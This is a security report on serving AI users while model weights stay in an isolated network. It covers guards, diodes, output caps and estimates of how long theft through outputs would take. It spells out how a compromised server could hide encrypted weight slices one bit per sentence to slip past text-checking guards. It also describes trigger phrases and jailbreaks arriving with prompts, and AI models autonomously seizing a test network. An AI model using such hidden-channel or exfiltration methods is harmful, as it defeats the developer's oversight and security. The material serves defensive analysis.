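# Serving public AI users from model weights kept in an isolated network

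## Why serving users conflicts with isolating the weights

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, a very long list of numbers. The developer sets the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and the same weights then produce every answer. A user's text is the prompt, and the model's reply is the completion. Models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. Engineers call the process of answering a prompt inference. A server holds the weights in memory, runs the prompt's tokens through them, picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the completion is finished.

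*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) argues that the weights are the part of a model most worth stealing. The American research organisation RAND published the report after interviews with about thirty experts in security and AI. Training a frontier model takes money, data, computing power and know-how that few organisations have, but a thief who gets the finished weights doesn't need to train one. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which cost little compared with training, and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights themselves may reveal. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can neither restrict nor monitor what the thief does with the copy.

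A developer that fears a state will steal its weights may therefore want to keep them on a network cut off from the internet. But its customers are on the internet, and they pay for the output of those weights.

### Air gaps, diodes and guards

An air-gapped network has no cable or radio connection to the outside world. People have to carry files in and out by hand, for instance on disks, and security staff can inspect each disk. This suits work that rarely needs to exchange data, but not a chat service whose users expect a reply within seconds. To serve the public from an isolated network, the developer has to replace the strict air gap with a controlled link between two sites. The inner site holds the weights and generates the completions, while the outer site deals with the users and holds no protected weights.

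Two kinds of device can control such a link. One is a data diode, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software fault can make it carry data backwards. RAND suggests using diodes for security logs, so that a server can send its records to a separate network but an intruder on the server cannot use the link to edit them. A diode pointing inward could carry prompts, but the completions still have to come out, and a second diode pointing outward would not stop stolen data from leaving with them.

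The other device, a cross-domain guard, passes only data that meets set rules on form and content. A guard on the outward link might require every message to be plain text, stay under a certain length and reply to a prompt that the system actually received. It can easily block a file of raw weights, but it cannot determine from a well-formed paragraph alone whether the model or an intruder's program generated it.

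### What RAND's security levels require

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND, whose five security levels rank systems by the attackers they can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
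| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while the SL5 row covers the handful they prioritize. RAND lists what it considers the minimum measures for each level, but stresses that the lists are a calibration aid, not a compliance standard.

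At SL4, the weights sit in a protected setup, which may be a single machine or a whole data center, and every outside connection must follow defined rules. All traffic passes through simple special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports little beyond inference requests. Hardware also limits the output rate so that the data released each year over all connections combined equals no more than a small share of the weights' size. RAND gives 5 percent as an example but says the right figure needs more research. Before completions leave, a separate component screens them for signs of malicious activity, and another step alters them slightly at random.

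SL5 keeps all of this and offers two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network. Information should rarely leave it, each removal needs the approval of several people, and the total across all routes may not exceed 50 gigabytes per month. The other is a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that lets banks and certificate authorities use a secret key without ever releasing it. Such a module would hold the weights and run inference but be physically unable to output them. External links would also add noise and delays to counter side channels, which leak information by means other than message content.

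RAND expects training and much of the research to take place on the isolated network, but puts public serving in the special modules because several people cannot approve each of a million completions. Nevo and colleagues knew of no existing module of this kind, so serving users under the strict isolation terms of SL5, the framework's most demanding level, depends on a device that still has to be invented. They judged SL5 as a whole unattainable in 2024. They also thought it infeasible to defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice.

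The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in 2026, is named after RAND's top security level and assumes the same adversary. It is meant to turn that level's goal into requirements for AI data centers. The labs' security is probably some way behind that level. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs had just finished SL2 or were getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on parts of SL4. The labs do not publish the information needed to confirm this estimate.

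### Two attackers

Two kinds of attacker might try to get the weights through completions. The first is an outsider who can only send prompts. Every completion depends on the weights, so the outsider learns something about the model and, with enough completions, can train an imitation. But the server has not been compromised and returns only what the model generates, so the outsider has no way to request the weights themselves.

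The other attacker controls the inference server and has an accomplice among the users. This is the case that makes isolation difficult, and it is the main concern from here on. The attacker could get malicious code onto the server at the inner site, perhaps through a tampered software update or a bribed employee. The accomplice then opens an ordinary paid account and sends a prompt containing an agreed phrase. The phrase triggers the malicious code, which encrypts the next slice of the weights and hides it in the wording of the completion. Where "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, for example, "big" can stand for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and a long answer offers many such choices. Because the completion reads as ordinary text, the guard passes it on and the outer site delivers it to the accomplice, who decodes the slice, stores it and sends the next prompt.

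This attack works even when the guard and the diode function as designed. The attacker doesn't need an accomplice either if they have also broken into the outer site, where they could read every user's completions. Any completion can then carry a slice of the weights, and limits on individual accounts no longer help.

### Why assume that the server is compromised

In 2024, RAND gave reasons to doubt that a developer could defend the inner site well enough to keep all malicious code off the server. Its list of ways to steal weights includes supply-chain attacks, the recruitment of staff and digital access to air-gapped networks. RAND also names the Iranian nuclear programme and several American intelligence agencies among the heavily protected organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

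A newer reason, from a December 2026 result, is that AI models can take over a simulated company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built its hardest such network to date, Zero Energy, with a security firm's help and without deliberately planting a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The stronger model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the first model to finish AISI's earlier, weakly defended network had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

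The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the target's systems. Their instructions were to gain administrative control of the research section, with no guidance on how to do it. They formed hypotheses about the services blocking them, ran experiments and built their own tools.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes test conditions that favoured the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows defence for stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and so reach protected services without first breaking into the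 outer machines.

Some of these caveats matter less for a developer with an isolated domain, while others still apply. A state that sets out to steal weights will not use a model with its safeguards on. The router mistake turned the exercise into something close to a test of what happens once the perimeter has failed, which is the situation considered here. AISI also cautions that few organisations today run a network entirely on their own premises, as Zero Energy did, but an inner site would be a network of that kind. However, a real inner site would have defenders on duty, and an intruder would have to get in through a narrow, guarded link, a supplier or an insider, whereas the models in the test faced an open network. The result therefore does not prove that an inference server will be compromised, but it does make it unwise to let the security of the weights depend on that server, given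 that a few hundred dollars' worth of computation is now enough to get through a network that specialists spent months securing.

### The confinement problem

If the server may be hostile, the remaining defence is to control what comes out of it. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that this is hard. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller (whoever asked it to do the work). He had in mind a customer who gives confidential data to a service written by somebody else. The service might do its job perfectly and also send the data to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong result, such a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

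Lampson sorted the escape routes into three groups. Storage channels are places where the program can write something that another program reads, such as a shared file, and the operating system can block them by fairly straightforward means. Covert channels are effects not meant for communication. For example, a program can make the whole machine run slower or faster, and an observer can read the changes as a signal. Legitimate channels are outputs the service must produce to function. Lampson's example was the bill, which the owner must receive and in which a malicious program can encode stolen data through what it charges.

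A completion is a legitimate channel in this sense, and it can carry far more information than a bill. The developer can close the storage channels at the inner site and work on the covert ones, but it can't close the completion channel without ending service to users.

The AI case is also worse than Lampson's in one respect, because the secret belongs to the service and the caller may be working with the thief. Lampson's 1973 problem was to stop a service from leaking its caller's secret to a third party. A server that met his condition perfectly, by communicating only with the user who sent the prompt, could still leak the weights to that user.

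### Terabytes against kilobytes

The defender does have one large advantage, because model weights take up far more space than most secrets. A modern encryption key is 32 bytes, so a single completion could hold many such keys. The research ideas behind a model are nearly as portable, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to a later RAND report. But a model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a terabyte. In 2024, RAND already put frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow.

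A 300-word answer, by contrast, is about 400 tokens, or roughly 2 kilobytes of plain text. A terabyte is 500 million times larger. Even if the intruder could replace every character of every answer with stolen data, the accomplice would need 500 million answers to collect the whole file. Hiding the data in word choices would take many times more. RAND also doubted that having only 1 percent of a model's weights would be meaningfully useful to anyone, though it warned that research on this question was at an early stage and its assessment might change.

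Because the weights are so large, an attacker needs time to send out a usable copy. This is called the exfiltration time, and it is why a cap on outbound data could protect weights but not a password. Comparing the weights with a single answer overstates this protection, however, because a public service sends out many answers. A service that sends ten million 2-kilobyte answers a day releases 20 gigabytes of text daily. It would pass RAND's monthly limit for an isolated network on the third day, and in a year it would send out about seven terabytes, several times the size of the model in the example. Whether the weights' size protects them depends on how much of that traffic an intruder can use to send them out.

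## How a prompt and its completion would cross the boundary

An intruder on the inference server can use only the traffic that the service lets out, so the danger depends on what crosses the boundary and in what form. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt outlined a way to run such a service in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The post's inner and outer data centers correspond to this report's inner and outer sites. The post is a sketch to build on rather than an engineering plan, because Greenblatt is not a security expert, wrote it in about four hours and had no specialist review it.

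The more official designs do not cover serving the public. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* prohibits external connections to its network and publicly accessible components on it, because it is mainly meant for labs that use their best models for their own research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) does describe facilities that serve a trained model. They have strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols between the partitions, meaning protocols mathematically proved to meet their specification. RAND thinks developers could build these facilities today with proven technology, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them a poor fit for general use.

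### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chat app, the app sends it over an encrypted connection to the outer site, which decrypts it. The outer site has to decrypt it because encrypted text looks like random bytes, and a guard can check almost nothing about those except how many there are. An intruder at the outer site can therefore read users' conversations.

The outer site then checks who the user is and what the account may do. In an ordinary AI data center, the part that faces outside networks does this job. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the American standards institute NIST, calls that part the "access zone" and describes it as one of four zones in a single computing environment. In the two-site design, the isolation boundary runs between the access zone and the machines that do the computing.

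Next, the outer site gives the request an ID and, if the answer involves chance, a seed. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server usually uses random numbers to pick one. A seed is a number from which a computer calculates a series of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same series. Greenblatt included it so that both sites could use the same series when compressing and decompressing the completion. The seed also helps with output verification, because it fixes choices that a compromised server could otherwise make freely.

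The prompt, the ID and the seed travel to the inner site over a one-way link. Greenblatt suggested making some of the cables physically one-way, since far more data might enter than leave, but did not know how easy that would be. Data diodes already do this, but most internet software relies on the receiver to confirm each packet and request lost ones again, and a diode cannot carry those replies back. The outer site can add redundant data that lets the receiver repair small losses itself, or the inner site can send its confirmations out through the guard, along with messages such as "busy, hold new requests". The second option gives the guard a little more traffic to check.

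At the inner site, a parser (a program that turns incoming bytes into structured data) splits the message into its fields, and the inference server runs the model on the prompt. The reply needs to contain only the ID and the completion, because the outer site still has the prompt stored under that ID. The guard checks the reply and passes it to the outer site, which uses the ID to find the user's connection, then encrypts the completion and delivers it.

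Chat users also expect to see the answer as the model generates it, so ordinary services stream the text, often one token at a time. Greenblatt would instead send a message about every ten tokens and batch many requests into it. One message might hold the next ten tokens for each of 128 users. Both sites know which requests belong to the batch, so a single ID of 8 or 16 bits can stand for all of them. Greenblatt would also write a new networking protocol for the link, because the standard one, TCP, adds its own header to every packet.

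These headers are a security problem as well as an overhead, because the sender can freely choose some of their values and hide data in them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that removes this freedom. They designed it to let inspectors check whether a data center complies with an international agreement on AI, but it comes close to a guard for inference traffic. The device sits just behind the point where the data center decrypts users' messages. It overwrites the free header fields with zeros or with random values that neither side controls, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. It also records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the content, which inspectors can later check against the operator's own records.

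Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device on hardware, and their software simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second (Mbit/s). They note that other researchers have built header-rewriting equipment for links of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

### How much delay the checks add

Let d be the time in seconds that a message takes to cross the boundary in either direction, including the guard's checks. Let r be the number of tokens the model generates per second, and n the number of tokens in each outgoing chunk. The first chunk takes n/r seconds to fill and another d seconds to cross, so the first text appears d + n/r seconds after the model starts generating.

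With d = 0.2, n = 10 and r = 50, this comes to 0.4 seconds. A server with no boundary and no chunks would deliver its first token after 0.02 seconds, so the boundary and the chunks together add 0.38 seconds. The prompt also takes 0.2 seconds to cross the boundary on the way in, so the total is about 0.6 seconds plus the time the model takes to process the prompt.

The delay does not grow after that. A new chunk of seven or eight words arrives every 0.2 seconds, which is much faster than people read. A 400-token answer takes 8 seconds to generate with or without the boundary, but with the boundary it finishes arriving 0.4 seconds later.

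Checking whole answers would add much more delay. If the guard has to hold a 400-token completion until the last token arrives, n becomes 400 and the user waits 8.2 seconds for the first word. For a 4,000-token report, the wait would be 80 seconds. Checking chunk by chunk avoids this, but the guard may then release the beginning of an answer that it would have blocked after checking the end.

Real guards can add much less than 0.2 seconds of delay. Everfox's *High Speed Guard* (2025) is the datasheet for a guard that the United States government has approved for transfers between classified networks. It gives latencies as low as 1.3 milliseconds. Forcepoint's *High Speed Guard Industrial Control Systems*, an older datasheet for the same product, gives typical latencies below 10 milliseconds. Both give a throughput of more than 9 Gbit/s.

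These are the makers' own numbers, and the 1.3 milliseconds is a best case for lightweight messages. Neither datasheet gives a figure for AI inference traffic, and Everfox announced its latest version as a product for military video, tactical messaging and command systems. The nearest published estimate for inference is theoretical. Cankaya and colleagues propose holding packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds to disguise their timing, compared with the roughly 30 milliseconds the model takes to generate one token. An allowance of 0.2 seconds therefore seems cautious, and leaves some time for slower checks such as running a small AI classifier over the text.

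The delay affects agents more than chat users. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and using each result in its next step. If the tools are outside the inner site, every call has to cross outward and its result has to cross back, which adds a delay of 2d. For an agent that makes 100 calls one after another, this adds about 40 seconds at d = 0.2 seconds.

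| Crossing time d | Basis for the figure | First text after generation starts (n = 10, r = 50) | Added to 100 sequential tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 ms | Best case from Everfox | 0.20 s | 0.26 s |
| 10 ms | Upper end of the typical range from Forcepoint | 0.21 s | 2 s |
| 100 ms | Longest holding time in the design by Cankaya and colleagues | 0.30 s | 20 s |
| 200 ms | Cautious assumption | 0.40 s | 40 s |

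The 40 seconds matter more when the model generates fewer tokens per step. If it generates 500 tokens before each call, 100 steps take 1,000 seconds at 50 tokens per second, and the crossings add only 4 percent. A coding agent that lists a folder, opens a file and runs a test may need only 50 tokens per step. Generation then takes 100 seconds, and the crossings add 40 percent, not counting tool running time.

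The developer can save some of this time by having the model send several independent calls at once. Running the tools beside the weights would avoid the crossings, except for tools such as web search that must reach the outside world. But it would also put users' code next to the machines that most need protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* rules this out by allowing only tested and signed software in its Weight Enclaves, the isolated subnetworks that hold the weights. It places experiments written by AI models on confined machines elsewhere on the network.

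### How much data has to cross

Text needs little bandwidth. A very large service that generated 1 terabyte of text a day, or 500 million answers of 2 kilobytes each, would send an average of about 93 Mbit/s. Ten terabytes a day would average about 930 Mbit/s, roughly a tenth of what Everfox states for a single guard. Link speed therefore wouldn't limit the service, but it wouldn't protect the weights either, since a link running at 9 Gbit/s could carry out a terabyte of stolen weights in 15 minutes if nothing else limited the transfer.

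Cankaya and colleagues estimate that every streamed token comes with about 200 bytes of packaging, while the token itself averages about 5 bytes. If all of this had to cross the boundary, 1 terabyte of text a day would become 41 terabytes a day, or 3.8 Gbit/s, and ten times as much text would need several guards in parallel. In the two-site design, the outer site can add the packaging after the text has crossed.

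If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, the 10-terabyte service needs 2.8 Gbit/s, which one guard can still handle. The developer has to build for that peak, because queues grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity. If demand runs 10 percent over capacity for an hour, the backlog takes six minutes to clear, and chat users will not wait that long. The developer could move jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising an archive, to the night. That would lower the peak, so an outbound cap could leave less spare capacity for an intruder to use when traffic is low.

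Images and video are harder to accommodate. A 1-megabyte image is as large as 500 text answers, and 100 million such images a day would average 9.3 Gbit/s and fill a guard by themselves. A ten-second video at 8 Mbit/s is as large as 5,000 answers. Guards may also handle files more slowly than messages. Everfox gives 1.8 to 3 terabytes an hour, or 4 to 6.7 Gbit/s, for one of its file-transfer methods. NATO's *Everfox Data Guard 780*, a catalogue entry for another guard, lists 6 Gbit/s for encrypted web traffic but only 200 gigabits an hour, or about 56 Mbit/s, for secure file movement.

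Running more guards in parallel would raise the capacity but cost more, and each image would still give an intruder hundreds of times more room for hidden data than a text answer does. It is often better to create the file at the outer site. For a chart or a spreadsheet, the model can write a short program for the outer site to run. For a photograph-like picture, the model can write a description for an image generator at the outer site, as long as the developer could accept the theft of that generator. This doesn't help if the image or video model itself needs protecting.

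Long prompts add inbound traffic, which is less of a concern than outbound traffic. A prompt of a million tokens, about 5 megabytes, crosses a 1 Gbit/s link in 40 milliseconds. Greenblatt thought most of the tokens a model processes might be prompt tokens, which don't have to leave the network. Cankaya and colleagues instead assume outbound traffic is at least of the same order as inbound, mainly because of the packaging.

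Agents can multiply the inbound traffic by resending the whole conversation at every step. If the history grows by 2,000 tokens per step, resending it over 100 steps adds up to about 50 megabytes. If the inner site keeps the history under the request's ID, only the new parts have to enter, about 1 megabyte in all, but the site then has to store users' data for longer.

### What a guard can and cannot check

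The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which lists ways to stop data from leaving a network. These include enforcing strict message formats, looking for unusual traffic patterns and monitoring for steganography, which is hiding a message inside innocent-looking data. NIST adds that off-the-shelf products generally lack the more advanced filters found in high-assurance guards.

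For a completion, the plain-text rule would also exclude attachments and invisible characters, and the length limit would apply to each ten-token chunk as well as to the whole answer. The guard could also check each message against a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may take. For instance, the ID must belong to an open request, and the chunk number must be one higher than the last. The sending machine can attach a cryptographic signature to show that the message came from that machine and that nobody altered it on the way.

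Guards can also clean up data as it passes. Everfox says its product can deliver something different from what the sender transferred. A guard for completions might remove double spaces and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets, since both are easy ways to hide data in text.

All of these checks leave the wording alone. The signature helps least, because a compromised server can sign stolen data as easily as an honest answer. The intruder's remaining problem is to choose words that carry the weights without looking strange, and the model itself makes that easy. The malicious code could work as follows:

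1. It encrypts a slice of the weights, which turns the slice into a series of random-looking bits.
2. It has the model generate a sentence and applies a secret function to it that turns any sentence into a 0 or a 1.
3. If the result matches the next bit of the encrypted slice, it sends the sentence. Otherwise it has the model generate a different one and tries again, needing two attempts per bit on average.
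4. The accomplice, who has the same secret function, applies it to each sentence received and so recovers the bits.

Every sentence in such an answer is one that the model might have generated without a hidden message. Because the encrypted bits look random, the sentences also appear about as often as they would if nothing were hidden, provided that the model had enough different sentences to choose from. A guard that only reads the text therefore has nothing to detect. An AI classifier might catch cruder methods, such as swapping synonyms until the prose becomes stilted, but this method leaves the model's sentences unaltered.

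Greenblatt was more hopeful that users would notice hidden data, because it would make answers weird or worse. This is a fair objection to methods that distort the text to carry more data. The method above avoids the problem by hiding only one bit per sentence, and it roughly doubles the server's work. The intruder has to trade speed against the risk of discovery, so inspecting the text may slow the theft but cannot rule it out.

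Cankaya and colleagues also conclude that the wording is the main problem. Once their device has rewritten the headers and fixed the timing, model outputs can carry orders of magnitude more hidden data than any other remaining channel. Their solution is to rerun the model. Someone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out what an honest server would have sent and compare it with what was actually sent. The guard could do this only if it also held the weights, and then it would need the same protection as the inference server.

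The *SL5 Standard* similarly asks developers to monitor for steganography but treats a physical limit on bandwidth as the hard cap in case the monitoring fails. *Cross domain approach and architecture*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise warns against treating cross-domain security as a single appliance between two networks that removes the risk. In the two-site design, the guard forces everything into a narrow format so that other measures only have to handle text of a known length.

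### Attacks that come in with the prompt

A one-way inbound link prevents data from leaving through it, but it can carry attacks in as easily as prompts. Anyone with an account can send data to the inner site, so an attacker has a way to plant malicious code there without bribing an employee or tampering with a supplier's software.

If users can upload images, recordings and documents, the easiest target is probably the parser, the program that decodes these files before the model processes them. Parsers are complicated because the file formats are. An attacker can craft a file that makes a faulty parser write data to the wrong part of memory. In the worst case, the computer then runs instructions that the attacker put in the file.

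The developer can therefore do the complicated decoding at the outer site, where a converter turns each picture into a plain grid of pixels, each recording into a series of sound measurements and each document into text. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with one byte for each of three colours is exactly 3 million bytes long, and the inner site hardly has to parse it. The uncompressed data is larger than the original file, but inbound capacity is cheap. If an attacker uses a malformed file to take over the converter, they gain control of a machine that holds no protected weights.

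The attacker could then use the converter to send anything towards the inner site, so the link has to enforce the simple format. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier* (2024) describes a product in which software converts incoming data into a simple protocol, and fixed hardware logic verifies that the result follows the protocol and meets the limits set for the application. The product never delivers the data in its original form.

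The outer site could treat text similarly, converting each prompt into tokens and sending only the token numbers to the inner site. The open model Qwen3-30B, for instance, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so valid token numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 151,935. Simple hardware can check that each number is in this range, and the inner site would no longer need software that handles arbitrary text.

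Conversion protects the parsers but does not change the prompt's meaning. It does not remove an agreed phrase that activates malicious code, or a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats such content as malicious code and requires developers to screen everything a model might take as input, including prompts, images, audio and video. But it also states that reliable detection is an open research problem and that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

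Its procedure would be hard to apply to a public service. The procedure holds external data in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. A training dataset can be held for days, but a chat prompt only for a fraction of a second. If a service receives ten million prompts a day and the screening flags one in a thousand, reviewers get 10,000 cases a day, each with a user waiting for an answer.

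Not all inputs come from account holders. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centers fetch outside data during inference, for example when a system looks up documents before it answers, and that agents exchange data with external systems. When an agent opens a web page, the page's text crosses into the inner site even though its author never passed the outer site's account checks, which only limit who can start a request.

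If malicious code is already on the server, the attacker can also control it through the inbound link. The attacker can use prompts to tell it which slice of the weights to send next, to resend a lost one, or to stop when investigators come close. Cankaya and colleagues put no limits on hidden data in inputs, because users' text is free-form. They mention that a device could reword prompts while keeping the meaning, though this might make the answers worse. Rewording would break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase but not one that depends on a topic, and it would damage requests in which every character matters, such as questions about code.

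Without malicious code on the server, hostile text can do much less. A jailbroken model may generate harmful answers, but generating text does not give it access to the file that stores its weights. It could gain that access if the developer gives it tools at the inner site, such as a way to run commands or open files, because a hostile web page could then steer it into using them. The developer can avoid this by having the model at the inner site only receive and return tokens and by running every tool elsewhere, though this requires extra boundary crossings.

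## How long theft through outputs would take

Even if a guard cannot find the stolen data in the completions, the developer can still make the theft slow. The exfiltration time T, in days, is

T = S / (k × L)

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, k is the factor by which the attacker can shrink them before sending, and L is the number of stolen bytes the attacker can get out per day.

S depends on how many weights the model has and how precisely the developer stores them. Two bytes per weight is common, but developers often round the weights of a model they serve, which shrinks the file to a half or even a quarter of that size. An attacker gains less from compressing a file that the developer has already rounded, so k and S must describe the same version of the file.

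L is the product of three numbers: the bytes of completions that leave each day, the share of those completions that the intruder can both alter and collect, and the fraction of each completion that can carry stolen data. An outbound cap limits the bytes that leave, and output verification reduces the fraction that can carry stolen data. The intruder can collect the largest share if they also control the outer site.

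An answer can carry more hidden data if it is allowed to look odd. *Defending against model weight exfiltration* (2025), a post by Roy Rinberg and four colleagues, notes that one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 could in theory carry about 17 bits. The answers would be gibberish, though, and a simple filter for improbable text would catch them. For text that still reads naturally, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes at most 5 bits per word, or roughly a tenth of the space the word takes up. The method described earlier, which hides one bit per sentence, is far slower. A 20-word sentence takes up about 120 bytes, or 960 bits, so the hidden data amounts to about a thousandth of the text.

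### Greenblatt's forecast from 2024

Greenblatt argued in a post for Redwood Research that a lab's best model might output less data over its lifetime than its weights contain. In that case, even an intruder who could use every outgoing bit would not finish stealing the weights.

The argument relied on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a fixed training budget and recommend about 20 training tokens per weight. Greenblatt expected the tokens a top model handles after training to outnumber its training tokens by at most a factor of ten or a hundred, and perhaps not at all. A lab that expected much heavier use would do better to spend more on training, because all those users would benefit from a better model. Greenblatt concluded that the number of generated tokens, excluding prompt tokens, might be similar to the number of weights.

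The gap between the size of a model's total output and the size of its weights is smaller than it seems. If a model generates as many tokens as it saw in training, it generates 20 per weight. Greenblatt hoped to compress each token to 0.1 bits, which would bring the output to 2 bits per weight, well below the 16 bits of an unrounded weight. With ten times as many tokens, the output would take up 20 bits per weight, more than the model itself.

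Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-6, which was then two generations away. It started from a compressed size of 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, for GPT-4. Each generation would use about 100 times more computing power and have about ten times more weights, so GPT-6 would take up 10¹⁴ bytes. Greenblatt imagined the model writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. That makes 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or about 10¹³ bytes at 0.1 bits per token, which is a tenth of the size of the weights.

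Greenblatt later added a check based on real traffic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 accounted for a tenth of them and the volume grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would generate 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months. Greenblatt gave the whole approach about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 percent chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

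### The forecast against published figures

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company's products process more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier. The total includes input, so the share that the models generated is a guess. If a tenth were output, and the strongest model generated a tenth of that output (the share Greenblatt assumed for GPT-4), that model would generate about 1.9 × 10¹⁴ tokens in six months, almost exactly Greenblatt's second estimate. The match is partly luck, since it depends on two guesses and a different company, but the volume forecast seems to have been reasonable.

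Greenblatt's forecast that GPT-6's weights would take up 100 terabytes was much too high. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but Elon Musk has put Grok 4 at 3 trillion weights and the planned Grok 5 at 6 trillion. At one byte per weight, they would take up 3 and 6 terabytes. Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026.

For a 3-terabyte model, those six months of output would come to 2.4 terabytes even at 0.1 bits per token. That is 80 percent of the size of the weights, compared with the 2.5 percent implied by Greenblatt's second estimate. An attacker who could shrink the weights 16 times would need only 8 percent of the output. Uncompressed, at 5 bytes per token, the output text would total 5.3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the model.

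Greenblatt noticed the trend early, writing in a follow-up comment on the Redwood Research post that the strategy was somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, were moving to smaller models. OpenAI's o1-mini generated 220 tokens per second, and Greenblatt guessed from this speed, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion weights. Models like o1-mini reason at length before they answer, which makes each answer expensive and gives developers a reason to keep the models small.

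The same comment gives a reason not to overreact, since users don't normally need to see a model's reasoning and it can stay at the inner site. If a model generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, less than a tenth of its output has to cross the boundary. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that headline token counts mostly measure computing effort, not real usage.

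Agents also inflate the token counts, because the model rereads the growing history at every step. In the earlier example of 100 steps with 2,000 new tokens each, the model processes about 10 million tokens. Only 200,000 of those are new, and some of the new ones are tool results from outside. Agent traffic could therefore reduce the share of tokens that leave the network to well below a tenth. If the share were 1 percent, the 5.3 terabytes a day would fall to 530 gigabytes.

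The volume is also growing fast. Google's model APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By late October the rate was nearly 32 billion, or about 46 trillion tokens a day, which was twice the rate of two quarters before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a figure more than ten times as high for all of China in June, but many companies and models share that traffic, so it would not all cross one boundary.

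Greenblatt's hope that a top model's lifetime output would be too small to hold its weights therefore looks doubtful for a popular service. A less widely used model's output could still be small enough, particularly if the model is large and most of the text it generates is hidden reasoning.

### The one-day estimate and its corrections

A simpler estimate has become common since then. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a 1-terabyte model and a service that sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day. An intruder who could use all of that traffic would need about one day to steal the weights.

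The traffic figure may already be too low. Weekly traffic at OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, reached 137 trillion tokens in early September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). That was 20 times its level at the start of the year. An intermediary's rapid growth is a poor guide to a whole lab's growth, but together with Google's numbers, it suggests that 1 terabyte a day is no longer an extreme assumption for a large developer.

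Commenters on the team's posts raised two objections. One was that a large service divides its traffic among several data centers, each of which could have its own lower cap. An intruder at one site can use only that site's output, so with ten equal sites the theft takes ten times as long. An intruder at all ten sites avoids this delay, because each site can send a different tenth of the weights. A tampered software update could give an intruder that access, since the developer probably runs the same software everywhere.

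The other objection was that customers would notice if the service stopped giving real answers for a whole day. An intruder who wants to stay hidden has to leave most of the traffic useful. If only a tenth of it can carry stolen data, the theft takes ten days instead of one. The one-day figure is still useful as a worst case because it does not assume that anyone would notice the theft. It also becomes more realistic as T gets shorter, since an intruder who needs only a few hours may not care about being discovered afterwards.

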